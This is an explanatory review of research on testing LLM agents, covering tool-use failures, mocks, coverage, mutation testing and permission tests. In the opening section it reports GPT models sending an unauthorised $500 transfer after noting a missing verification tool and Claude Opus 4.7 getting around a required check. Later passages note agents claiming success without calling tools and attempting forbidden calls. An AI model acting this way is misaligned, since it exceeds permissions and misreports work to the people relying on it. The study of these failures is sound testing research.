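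| Model | Pairs with a missing detail | Pairs with a missing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 38.0% |

Newer models have clearly improved at noticing a missing tool. They have improved less at noticing missing details, and even the best model failed three pairs in ten. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

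In individual cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and then sent an unauthorised transfer of $500. A test that checked only for a completed transfer would have passed both models. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool.

In other tasks, the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working, for instance when two records contradict each other. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had already returned the information showing it should stop, so better tools would not have prevented those failures.

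### The right value, then another answer

When an agent gives a wrong answer after using a tool, it is often unclear whether it sent the tool the wrong query, never read the result, or read the result but answered with something else. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found a way to tell these errors apart without a human or a language model as judge.

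The researchers used PHREEQC, a deterministic program that simulates water chemistry, so the same input file always produces the same values. Agents wrote input files, ran the simulator and answered 158 multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, the researchers re-ran every input file in their logs, covering 11,007 simulator calls, and searched everything the agents had read. For each question with a numerical answer, they could check whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it. An agent's accuracy is the product of these three rates, plus the share of questions it answered correctly without having seen the value.

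The experiment varied how the simulator's report reached the agent. Some harnesses paste a long result into the conversation, while others save it as a file and give the agent a table of contents, which keeps the conversation short. The agent can also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, to more digits than the report gives.

When they had the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly read their own file instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about 10%. In one run, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of a solution. The report gave 2.751, which was one of the options. The agent read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

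When truncating and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 picked the truncated value in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. The researchers tried two instructions to correct this, with the following results for GPT-5.2.

| How the report reaches GPT-5.2 | Report unopened | Computed the correct value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the conversation | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
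| As a file with a table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| As a file, with an instruction to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| As a file, with an instruction to answer from the report | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

The agent computed the correct value about as often in every condition, so the loss in accuracy came afterwards. Telling the agent which file to trust reduced the loss, but telling it how to round did not. To rule out differences in the simulations as the cause, the researchers also stopped GPT-5.2 just after a successful simulation and continued with each form of delivery. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

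A difference of 0.001 in pH would rarely matter outside a test whose options differ in the last digit. But GPT-5.4 often skipped the report even without such options. When the researchers asked for the number itself, the model received no part of the report in 97 of 145 questions. The GPT models ran with default settings, and more explicit reasoning might change the result.

GPT-5.4's overall accuracy was about the same with either form of delivery, so its score did not reveal the problem. But its score rose by about eight points when the researchers told it to answer from the report. A developer can look for this habit by checking the traces for the last file the agent opened before answering.

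## What do developers test, and what do simulated models and tools hide?

Developers can record traces with monitoring services, but Huo and colleagues observe that they rarely turn what they learn from those traces while debugging into automated tests that run again after the next change. In open-source projects, developers mostly test the ordinary code around the model. A fifth to a quarter of these tests replace some real component with a stand-in.

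### Ten patterns in 759 tests

Hasan and colleagues studied Python agent frameworks and the applications built with them. In June 2025 they searched GitHub for frameworks and kept the 39 that had at least 1,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and at least one test file. They then found 7,397 repositories that import one of these frameworks, many of them toy projects or one-off experiments. They kept the 439 applications that had at least two contributors, a month of activity, regular changes and more than one test file.

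A test function is a short piece of code that sets up a situation, runs one part of the program and checks the outcome. The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications contained 110,891, not counting tests copied from the frameworks. The researchers drew random samples of 377 functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications.

The sample drew on each project in proportion to its number of test functions. Ten applications held about 70% of all application tests, so they should fill about 70% of the application sample, leaving roughly 115 places for the other 429 applications. The application figures therefore describe a few heavily tested projects better than they do a typical agent.

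Two researchers independently read 15% of the sampled functions and noted how each one set up its test conditions and checked the outcome. They started with patterns from earlier studies and could add new ones. After they agreed on names, the agreement between their labels was 0.88 for frameworks and 0.85 for applications, where 1 means identical labels. The final list has ten patterns, and one function can contain several.

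| Pattern | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based testing | Compares a result with an expected value or condition | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterized testing | Runs the same check on several inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative testing | Checks that bad input or a failure produces the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Replaces a component with a mock or a similar stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% |
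| Membership testing | Checks that the output contains a certain item | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks which calls a mock received | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot testing | Compares the output with a saved earlier version | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range analysis | Checks that a value lies within plausible bounds | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Fixes the model's randomness setting | 0.5% | 0.8% |
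| DeepEval | Has a second language model score the output | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Eight of the ten patterns come from older software or from machine learning. Only hyperparameter control and DeepEval, a pattern named after a testing library, deal specifically with a model whose output varies. Test doubles appear somewhat more often than the 15% an earlier study found in traditional software, though the two studies counted slightly differently.

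An example from Hasan and colleagues shows how a test double can hide a change in the real service. The function under test asks OpenAI's service to turn the words "Panda emoji" into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The test intercepts the network request, returns a saved response from a file and checks that the embedding isn't empty. If OpenAI changed the format of its responses, the function might break, but the test would still pass because the saved response would stay the same.

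Another example uses a real model with its randomness set to zero. The test tells the agent to call a tool named PrintHeaders twice and to say "error" if either result lacks headers. The test passes if the reply doesn't contain "error", so an agent that replies "success" without calling the tool also passes. This is a realistic risk, because skipping the tool was the most common failure for nearly every model in ToolFailBench.

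### Where the effort goes

The researchers also assigned each function to the part of the agent it tests, which was harder to judge. Their first independent labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.87 only after a third researcher settled the disagreements.

| Part of the agent under test | Frameworks | Applications |
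|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 30% | 39% |
| The same resources plus workflows, logs and outputs, and limits such as timeouts | 65% | 76% |
| The model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for tools and workflows as over 70%. In the detailed results, only the applications exceed 70%, and only when logs, outputs and limits are included. The 30% and 39% for resources also cover parsers, databases and code that converts data, so the share of tests for tools that a model can call is smaller.

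Whichever figure one uses, developers test the model itself very little. An earlier study found that 24% to 30% of the testing effort in conventional machine-learning projects went into the model. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on parts they can control and observe. Cost may be another reason, since using a leading reasoning model as a judge can cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations.

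This allocation makes sense for settings, schemas and the code that runs tools, because the bug reports discussed earlier contain many faults there and ordinary tests can catch them easily. It is harder to defend for prompts, because a provider can update a model without notice and change how it responds to the same text. Unit tests also miss faults in tool descriptions. A unit test of `refund_order`, for example, does not check the description that left out the cents.

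The 1% for prompts probably understates how often tests exercise them. Each function received only one label, so a test that runs a whole workflow with a real model may count as a workflow test even though it also uses the prompt. The study also covered only files whose names begin with `test_`, so it would miss evaluation scripts with other names.

### What projects have, and whether it works

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars in May 2026, most of them for programming, browsing or personal assistance. They searched whole repositories, including evaluation scripts and documentation, and found conventional tests in 137 (87.3%), tests related to security or safety in 95 (60.5%), and evaluations, benchmarks or similar material in 78 (49.7%).

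About half the projects have some way to examine a model's choices, though few individual test functions do so. Gemini CLI's evaluations, for instance, check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Tests for the browser agent browser-use check that it blocks forbidden websites, even those with disguised addresses.

Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In a prompt injection, a web page, file or tool result contains text that the model follows as an instruction. This is also a gap between expected and actual behaviour, because the developer assumed the tool would supply information, not commands.

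Dai and colleagues recorded which tests a repository contains but not whether they work, so a project counts as having safety tests even if those tests could never fail. The shares are therefore best read as upper limits on how many of these projects have effective tests of each kind, leaving aside any tests that companies keep private. The researchers also did not measure how well their reviewers agreed, because the categories changed during the work.

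*Tangent: An Empirical Study of Testing Practices for LLM-Based Agent Applications* (Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings. According to Huo and colleagues' summary, only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concern security. This is compatible with the 60.5% above, which counts projects with at least one such test. Developers give little attention to slow or unreachable tools and decide for themselves when they have tested enough. Rangeet Pan co-wrote both papers, so the summary should be well informed.

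Some developers also limit the damage by having a person intervene after a few steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of practitioners with 86 deployed systems, reports that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A person who reads the shop's refund before it goes out might notice 0.25 dollars on the payment screen, but would not notice anything wrong in the agent's message.

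### Structural testing, step by step

A test that checks only the final message has the same limitation. Structural testing also covers the steps inside the agent. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe a version they developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services, with code that anyone can reuse.

The developer first makes the agent record traces. Each user message gets its own trace, which lists every important operation, such as a request to the model or a tool call, with its start time, end time and details. A shared conversation number links the traces of a longer exchange.

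Next, the developer replaces the model with a mock that has the same interface and a prepared list of replies, some of which are text and others tool calls. The harness processes them as it would a real model's output. The mock responds immediately and costs nothing per word.

Finally, the test compares the trace with what the developer expected. Suppose the mug shop has a second tool, `list_orders`, and a customer asks how much they have spent this year. In simplified code, a structural test could look like this:

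```python
model = MockModel([
    tool_call("list_orders", {"customer_id": "C-17"}),
    text("You have spent 3,000 dollars this year."),
])

trace = run_agent(model, "How much have I spent this year?")

expect(trace).tool_call("list_orders") \
    .with_input({"customer_id": "C-17"})
```

The test fails if the harness drops the customer number, calls another tool or never runs the call. It cannot show that a real model would choose `list_orders`, because the developer wrote that choice into the script.

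Developers don't have to mock the model. In one test by Kohl and colleagues, a driver gives a support agent a new phone number, and a real model decides what to do. The test checks that the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the new number. Because the test checks the calls, not the wording of the reply, a developer can translate the driver's request into German or Chinese and keep the same checks.

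Another of their tests mixes the two approaches. Prepared replies take the conversation through a greeting and a diagnosis of the car, and a real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test then checks that the agent fetched the car's status and booked an appointment. The two checks look alike in the code, but only the second tests the model's decision, because the real model made the booking. The status call was scripted, so checking for it confirms only that the harness and the tool worked.

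The booking check also shows that an assertion can be too strict. It requires the reason for the appointment to read "install winter tires", so a model that booked the right slot but wrote "winter tire installation" would apparently fail. Exact matching suits numbers, dates and identifiers better than free text.

Kohl and colleagues report that traces helped their developers find the causes of failures faster and that automated checks kept faulty versions out of production. They do not report how many faults were found, and they did not compare teams with and without structural tests. Their account shows that the method is workable in two industrial projects, but not what share of faults it detects.

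### Which part is real?

What such a test can detect depends largely on which parts it simulates. The table assumes that the harness is always real.

| Arrangement | Mismatches a test can reveal | Mismatches it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mock model, real tool | The harness changes a value or mishandles an unusual reply; the tool behaves differently from its description | The model skips the tool, sends the wrong values or misreports the result |
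| Real model, mock tool | The model skips the tool, misuses it or ignores its result | The live tool differs from the mock in its units, limits, speed or errors |
| Real model, real tool | Any of these, if the situation occurs and the oracle checks for it | Unusual replies and failures that happen not to occur during the run |

A mock model is especially useful for producing rare replies on demand. It might take many runs for a real model to omit the `coworker` argument again and reproduce the CrewAI bug, but a mock can omit it every time. The test then shows how the harness handles the missing argument, though not how often users will encounter the problem.

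Mock tools can present a real model with situations that would be expensive or dangerous to arrange in a live system. Kohl and colleagues test an agent that investigates failures in cloud services. Their mock tools return the logs and settings that removing a firewall rule would produce, so they can check, without breaking a real network, whether the agent identifies the missing rule as the cause. A later section covers tools that fail or return false information on purpose.

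Tests that use a real model and real tools can check things that developers only assume when they use mocks. LangChain recommends integration tests with real network calls to confirm that credentials and schemas match and that responses arrive quickly enough. These tests are slower and more expensive, and their results vary from run to run. They may also leave behind real orders or refunds if nobody cleans up.

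Developers can also mock both the model and the tool. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but the test then covers only the harness. Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test with every component mocked reveals little about the integration.

### A mock that returns everything at once

In the `list_orders` example, the live version is paginated, like many services that return long lists. Each call returns at most 50 orders, along with a marker that the agent can send back to get the next page. The agent's developer doesn't know this and writes a mock that returns the whole list.

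The customer in the test has placed 120 orders this year at 25 dollars each. With a real model and the mock tool, the agent receives all 120 orders, correctly replies that the customer has spent 3,000 dollars, and passes the test. After release, the same agent receives only 50 of the orders. The system reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that the total is 1,250 dollars.

The structural test shown above, which uses a mock model, would also pass with the live tool. The harness makes the expected call, the tool returns 50 orders and a marker, and the mock model replies "3,000 dollars" because that is its next scripted line. The trace now contains evidence of the mismatch, but the test checks only the tool's input. If the test also required 120 orders in the result, it would fail, and the developer would learn that the tool returns orders in pages.

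A developer who already knows that the tool returns orders in pages can write three calls into the mock model's script, to fetch 50, 50 and 20 orders. That test confirms that the tool accepts the marker and returns the remaining orders, but it doesn't show that a real model would make all three calls.

When both the model and the tool are real, the outcome depends on the model. It may respond to the marker by fetching the other pages, or it may add up only the orders it already has. A test can detect this error by comparing the reply with the total in the shop's database, but only if the test customer has more than 50 orders. Test accounts often have three, so the most realistic setup can also miss the fault.

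Fixing this problem is probably easier than testing for it. The shop's code could fetch every page before returning a result, or return the total directly so that the model doesn't have to add 120 numbers. If the list has to stay paginated, the developer should mention the pagination in the tool description.

### How closely does the stand-in match the real tool?

The developer's mock was wrong because it was based on the developer's idea of the service. A recording of a real exchange avoids this problem. In *Testing GenAI Applications*, Cole recommends saving the web traffic between a program and an AI service, removing secrets such as passwords, and replaying it in later tests. This makes the tests repeatable, and the recording still provides evidence that the program and the service once worked together. Cole prefers this to the common practice of rerunning a flaky test until it passes.

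For the café owner, a recording of `list_orders` would contain the first 50 orders and the marker, so a test with a real model could expose the wrong total. A recording from a customer with fewer orders would not expose it. A real model may also phrase its request differently each time, and if the agent adds a date range that nobody recorded, the test has no response to return.

Recordings also go out of date, since one made in March cannot include a change made to a service in June. Cole mentions undocumented changes to cloud services as one reason these applications are hard to test. Replay software that matches requests by web address alone will also return the same recorded model reply after a developer rewrites the entire prompt, so the test passes without testing the new prompt.

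A language model can simulate the tool instead, as in ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding risky behaviour by agents. Developers can then test an agent with a tool that nobody has built yet, and the simulated tool can respond to requests that nobody anticipated. But a simulator that has only the tool's description lacks any details the description leaves out. When simulating `refund_order`, it might well treat 25 as dollars, as the agent did, and the test wouldn't reveal that the real tool would refund the customer only 25 cents.

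Coding agents now write mocks too. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) introduces MockBench, a benchmark for the mocks and related checks that language models generate. It measures whether the generated tests run, whether the mocks behave like those human developers wrote for the same code, and whether the tests still detect incorrect calls between components. These are separate questions because a mock that accepts any call can let a test run but keep it from failing when a call is wrong.

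MockBench compares a coding agent's mock with the developers' own mock, not with the live service. If the shop's programmer and the agent both wrote a `list_orders` that returned everything at once, the agent's version would match perfectly, and its high score would show that it had reproduced the programmer's assumption.

Developers can check a mock against its live counterpart with a contract test, which sends the same requests to both and compares the responses. For `list_orders`, the number of orders and the presence of a marker would differ immediately. For `refund_order`, the responses might be identical, since the mock and the live tool both return "success" for an amount of 25. They differ in the payment that follows, so the comparison has to include the refund that the payment service records.

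A mock tool's description also has to match the live tool's. Huo and colleagues call for mocks that reproduce both the tool's results and the effect of its description on the model. If the mock's description is clearer than the live tool's, for example because it adds "in cents", the test is easier than the task the agent will face in use.

### When the testers are wrong about the environment

Huo and colleagues also advise organisations to run the complete agent before release in a staging environment, which is a copy of the production system with its own data and accounts. Testers can give the agent realistic tasks there and then inspect the files, database records and outside services. The approach relies on the copy resembling the real system and being separate from it.

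A test can do damage if the testers are wrong about its environment. Suppose they tell an agent that it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a practice network. If somebody has mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, the agent may attack a real company's computers instead. An oracle that checks only whether the break-in succeeded would pass the run, even though the testers' description of the environment was false.

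If someone copies a shop's live payment key into its test settings, every run of the end-to-end refund test sends a customer real money. The tests will still pass, because the refunds exist and have the right status. To prevent this, each run can start by checking that the key belongs to a test account and that the live payment service is unreachable, and stop if either check fails.

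## Would existing tests notice a fault in the code that connects model and tools?

Developers of open-source agents put most of their testing effort into tools and workflows, but a project can have thousands of tests that still miss most faults. A test may never run the faulty line, or may run it without checking its effect. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and mutation testing measures how many deliberately inserted faults they detect.

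### Running a line without checking it

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes, such as the true and false of an `if`, that the tests reach. The following function, part of a simplified harness for the mug shop, runs a tool call that the model wrote and returns the result under the call's identifier.

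```python
def run_tool_call(call, tools):
    if call.name not in tools:
        return {"id": call.id, "error": "unknown tool"}
    result = tools[call.name](**call.arguments)
    return {"id": call.id, "content": result}
```

The shop has one test for this function, with a mock tool that returns "success" whatever it receives.

```python
def test_refund_call():
    mock_refund = lambda **anything: "success"
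    call = Call(id="c1", name="refund_order",
                arguments={"order_id": "1182", "amount": 25})
    reply = run_tool_call(call, {"refund_order": mock_refund})
    assert reply["content"] == "success"
```

The test runs three of the four lines in the function's body, so line coverage is 75%. It reaches one of the two outcomes of the `if`, so branch coverage is 50%.

In mutation testing, a program makes copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change. The tests "kill" a mutant if they all pass on the original code and at least one fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Here are four possible mutants of the shop's function.

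| Change | Does the test run the line? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `not in` becomes `in` | Yes | The test fails, which kills the mutant |
| `**call.arguments` disappears, so the tool receives nothing | Yes | The mock still returns "success", and the mutant survives |
| The identifier in the last line becomes `None` | Yes | The test ignores the identifier, and the mutant survives |
| The text "unknown tool" becomes empty | No | The mutant survives |

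The mutation score is 25%. If the developer also checks that the mock received order 1182 and the amount 25, the score rises to 50% while coverage stays the same. If she instead adds a test that calls an invented tool and checks nothing, both kinds of coverage rise to 100% and the score stays at 25%.

Tests often cannot achieve a perfect score, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 1" makes no difference when the value is a whole number. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, notes that no general procedure can identify all such mutants.

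### Which harness code depends on the model?

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, applied these measures to the part of the harness that handles what a model writes. They call it LLM-dependent harness code. If H is the set of statements in the harness and S the set of statements that call a model, the definition is:

LDH = { h ∈ H | h depends on some s ∈ S }

Code can depend on the model's output directly or through other statements, and the dependence can be on data or control. In the shop's function, the line that runs the tool has a data dependence because the model generated the arguments. The line that returns "unknown tool" has a control dependence because the tool name in the model's output determines whether it runs, even though the returned text is fixed. Code that reads a tool's result also depends on the model's output if that output led to the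 call.

To find this code, the researchers wrote an analysis program that marks the value returned by each model call. The program follows that value through assignments, fields, function arguments and return values, marking each statement it affects, until another pass would mark nothing new. General tools for this kind of analysis don't recognise the many libraries and wrappers through which a harness can receive a model's output, so the researchers had to add that information.

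The researchers studied ten popular open-source agents written in Python or TypeScript. Each had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a recent release and a test suite that they could run. Model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines in an average system but 32% of the branches, which makes sense because much of this code branches on the model's response. They then inserted faults into this code with two standard mutation tools, mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for TypeScript.

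| System | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | General tasks | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | Coding | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| Browser Use | Browsing | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
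| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| PR-Agent | Code review | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average | | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

In an average system, the tests would miss about two of every three inserted faults. For 38% of the faults, the tests never ran the altered code, and for another 26% they ran it but still passed. They therefore detected only somewhat more than half of the faults in the code they did run.

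Across systems, too, higher coverage doesn't always mean a higher mutation score. SWE-agent's tests run far more of the model-dependent code than Browser Use's tests do, yet kill slightly fewer mutants. The number of tests is also a poor predictor of the score. Aider and PR-Agent are about the same size and have 489 and 478 tests, but Aider's score is twice as high.

The three TypeScript systems have the three highest scores, which may be partly due to Stryker, the tool used to measure them. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a paper on tests whose expectations change along with the fault, points out that Stryker by default counts a mutant as killed if it makes the tests time out. But the same three systems also have the highest line coverage, so the tool is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

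Xiong and colleagues argue that developers neglect model-dependent code in particular, but their coverage figures support this only weakly. Average coverage across the entire projects is 49% of lines and 37% of branches, and the model-dependent code has slightly lower line coverage but slightly higher branch coverage. They inserted no faults into the rest of the code, so it is unclear whether 33.60% is low for these projects. The figures also exclude evaluations run outside a project's test suite, and about half of open-source agents have some material for such evaluations.

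### The conditions that tests reach least

The researchers also randomly sampled 700 conditions from the model-dependent code and sorted them by what they control. The tests reached every outcome of 26% of the conditions, some outcomes of 25%, and no outcome of 50%.

| What the condition handles | Conditions in the sample | Tests reach every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that the model proposes | 165 | 38% |
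| Results and other feedback from the environment | 87 | 18% |
| Recovery from errors | 51 | 18% |
| Coordination of agents and steps | 98 | 14% |

Code for handling proposed tool calls is the easiest of these to test, probably because the tool schema lists what a call may contain. A programmer can write one valid call, one with an unknown tool name and one with a missing argument. Error recovery is harder to test because the test must first make something go wrong, often after several steps. Yet many of the bugs that developers report occur in error recovery, such as the loops in which Gemini CLI returns an error to the model and the model repeats its mistake.

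Kimi Code's high scores suggest reusable test helpers as one remedy. Its developers wrote helpers that build complete mock model responses, replay realistic sequences of messages and imitate the services that the harness connects to. To test a new situation, a programmer changes one detail and reuses the rest. OpenClaw also has many mocks, but its developers organised them case by case, so each new test needs more setup. However, the researchers chose these two projects for comparison after seeing the scores, and Kimi Code is a fifth of OpenClaw's size, which may also make it easier to test.

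### Generating tests that respect the harness's contracts

The researchers used this observation to build HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code. It relies on what they call agent-harness contracts, the requirements that one part of the harness must meet for the next part to work. For example, a model provider usually returns a tool call's arguments as JSON text, which the harness converts into values. If a mock response contains already converted values, the conversion will crash and the test will never reach the code it was meant to examine.

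HarnessTester first runs the existing tests and picks model-dependent code that they don't reach. It then asks the language model to write a test for that code, with instructions about contracts. The test should give responses and tool results the form they have in real use, build the history that the agent would have at that point, and place each mock where the harness will use it. It should also try a new kind of behaviour rather than a variant of one already tested.

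The model usually needs more of the program's code to follow these instructions. If the target code needs an `Action` object, for example, the model can request the definition by naming the file and the object. A retrieval tool returns the definition, which shows the fields an `Action` must have and their types. HarnessTester runs the resulting test, lets the model revise it, and moves on to the next piece of uncovered code.

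In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. The researchers compared it with four test generators for ordinary software, all running on the same model, GPT-5-mini. HarnessTester's average gain in line coverage was 76% larger than that of the best competitor for each system, and its gain in mutation score was 70% larger.

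The researchers tested the method with and without support for contracts to see how much that support contributes. The gains in line and branch coverage were both about 96% larger with it, and they were larger in all ten projects. On OpenHands, the gain in line coverage fell by 43% when the researchers removed the instructions alone and by 37% when they removed the retrieval tool alone.

### Old bugs and new ones

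To see whether these tests find real faults, Xiong and colleagues collected 250 bugs that developers of the ten systems had fixed. All the fixes changed model-dependent code, and no existing test had exposed any of the bugs. Each test generator received the faulty version and the name of the function or class that the developers later repaired, but not the repair or the bug report. A bug counted as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, and a reviewer agreed that the test had exposed the same bug.

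| Generator | Bugs detected, of 250 | False positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
| HarnessTester without contracts | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
| Best competitor for each language | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

HarnessTester detected many more bugs than its competitors, but still only 43 of 250, or about 17%. The experiment also made its task easier by directing it to functions that were later repaired, which a developer looking for unknown bugs couldn't identify in advance.

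To reveal a fault, a test must reach the faulty code, and its expected result must differ from what that code produces. The model writing the tests can miss faults because it sees only the faulty version and has to work out the intended behaviour from names, comments and neighbouring code. If it takes its expected value from the code itself, the test will pass and preserve the bug.

Another obstacle is recreating the circumstances of a failure. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for harness bugs using both the bug report and the developers' repair. With its best model, the system reproduced 63 of 225 bugs (28%). It built a working environment for only 93 of them, since agents depend on many outside services and packages. This problem probably affected HarnessTester less, because its makers chose systems whose tests they could run.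 Still, AgentBug-Smith was given the answer and reproduced only 28% of the bugs, so HarnessTester's 17% without it looks more respectable.

HarnessTester also spent an average of only 31 cents per bug, using a small, cheap model. A stronger model might find more bugs, but the evidence for this is modest. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) tried four prompts with ten model configurations on 100 Python classes. Model choice affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as prompt choice, but explained only about 2% of the variation.

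The count of seven false positives probably understates how many a developer would see. A test with a badly built mock often fails on both the faulty and the repaired version, and the experiment discarded such tests automatically. A developer has no repaired version to compare with, so they would have to read each failing test. One of the seven false positives was a test that left a required field out of a tool call and checked whether the harness could handle the omission. The reviewers rejected it because other code guarantees that field. That judgement is right only if the guarantee holds for everything a model might write. In the CrewAI bug described earlier, the model omitted the required `coworker` argument and the harness ran the tool anyway.

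The researchers then ran HarnessTester on recent releases of the same systems, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. They inspected the failing tests by hand and found 122 real bugs, 88 of which were new to the developers. Eleven of the new bugs could not be reported because they were in Roo Code, whose GitHub repository had closed to new reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77, or about 90%, and had fixed or begun to fix 64 by the time of the paper. Using the language model cost about $82. The paper does not report how many failing tests were false alarms, so developers cannot tell how much time they would spend checking failures.

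One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which can save a history of the agent's actions. Before saving, it replaces passwords and similar secrets with a placeholder. The replacement worked for plain text and simple lists, but not for a list inside another list, such as the rows of a table. A secret that the agent had typed into a table would be readable in the saved file, with no crash or visible error to alert the user. To expose the bug, the test had to create a valid action with a nested list, attach it to a valid history, save the history and look for the secret in the file. Neither the competing generator nor HarnessTester without contracts found the bug.

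Cheng and colleagues found that only 47% of the harness repairs they examined came with a test that would catch the bug if it returned.

### Faults in who may do what

An agent can also fail because of how its developers arranged its parts. In an airline example from OpenAI's software kit for agents, a triage agent receives every message and hands the conversation to one agent for common questions or to another for seat changes. The question agent may look up answers but must not change a seat. A developer can break this arrangement with a single edit, such as deleting a handoff.

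*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) lists what a thorough set of tests should exercise in an agentic workflow. The list for its airline example has 13 items: three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four handoffs, and four forbidden combinations of agent and tool. A forbidden combination counts as tested only if the trace shows an attempt, a block or a refusal. If the question-answering agent never tried to change a seat, the restriction may have worked, or the test may not have given the agent a reason to try. Across ten workflows, the paper's tests tried to provoke forbidden calls for 248 such combinations, and agents attempted the call in 23 of them.

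*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) inserts faults into the same ten workflows, which contain 49 agents and 47 tools. It defines fourteen mutation operators, each of which makes one kind of change.

| Part of the workflow | Changes |
|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove one, redirect it, reverse it, or add one that should not exist |
| Tools | Take away an agent's access, switch its access to another tool, make a tool return errors or malformed data, or rename a tool |
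| Restrictions | Turn a forbidden call into a permitted one, forbid a permitted call, or delete a restriction without permitting the call |
| Agents | Remove an agent, swap the instructions of two agents, or clear one agent's instructions |

This produced 1,084 mutants after the researchers limited how many each operator could contribute. Because a language model's behaviour varies, they ran each test three times on the original workflow and three times on the mutant. They counted a test as detecting the fault if at least two of the three mutant runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model.

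Three criteria define what counts as noticing a fault. The structural criterion compares which tools the agents used, which calls the harness blocked and which handoffs took place. The outcome criterion compares the order of the steps and whether the agent completed the task or declined it. The safety criterion checks for a successful call that the original workflow forbids.

The researchers then imitated three common testing styles. Smoke tests cover the agents within two handoffs of the entry point, along with their tools. Task tests cover one thing each agent should do and, where possible, one use of a tool. Random tests cover a 10% sample of everything on the list.

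| Criterion | Mutants it could detect | Smoke tests | Task tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 983 | 71.7% | 56.0% | 48.8% |
| Outcome | 1,010 | 72.5% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Safety | 177 | 55.9% | 50.3% | 40.1% |

The complete list of tests scores 100% under every criterion by definition, because a mutant was counted only if some test on that list detected it. The three imitations are much smaller subsets of the list. For the airline workflow, the complete list has 13 tests, the task tests number five, and the random sample has about one. Part of the gap therefore comes from the number of tests, and the experiment doesn't compare suites of equal size.

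The structural criterion detected nearly all removed handoffs and tools if a test used them. It missed some broken tools, because an agent that calls a failing tool still makes the expected call. The outcome criterion detected 27 more mutants, 17 of which were broken tools that led the agent to decline the task or take different steps. Neither criterion detected 18 of the 80 broken-tool mutants, so in those cases the agent seems to have behaved the same as it did with a working tool.

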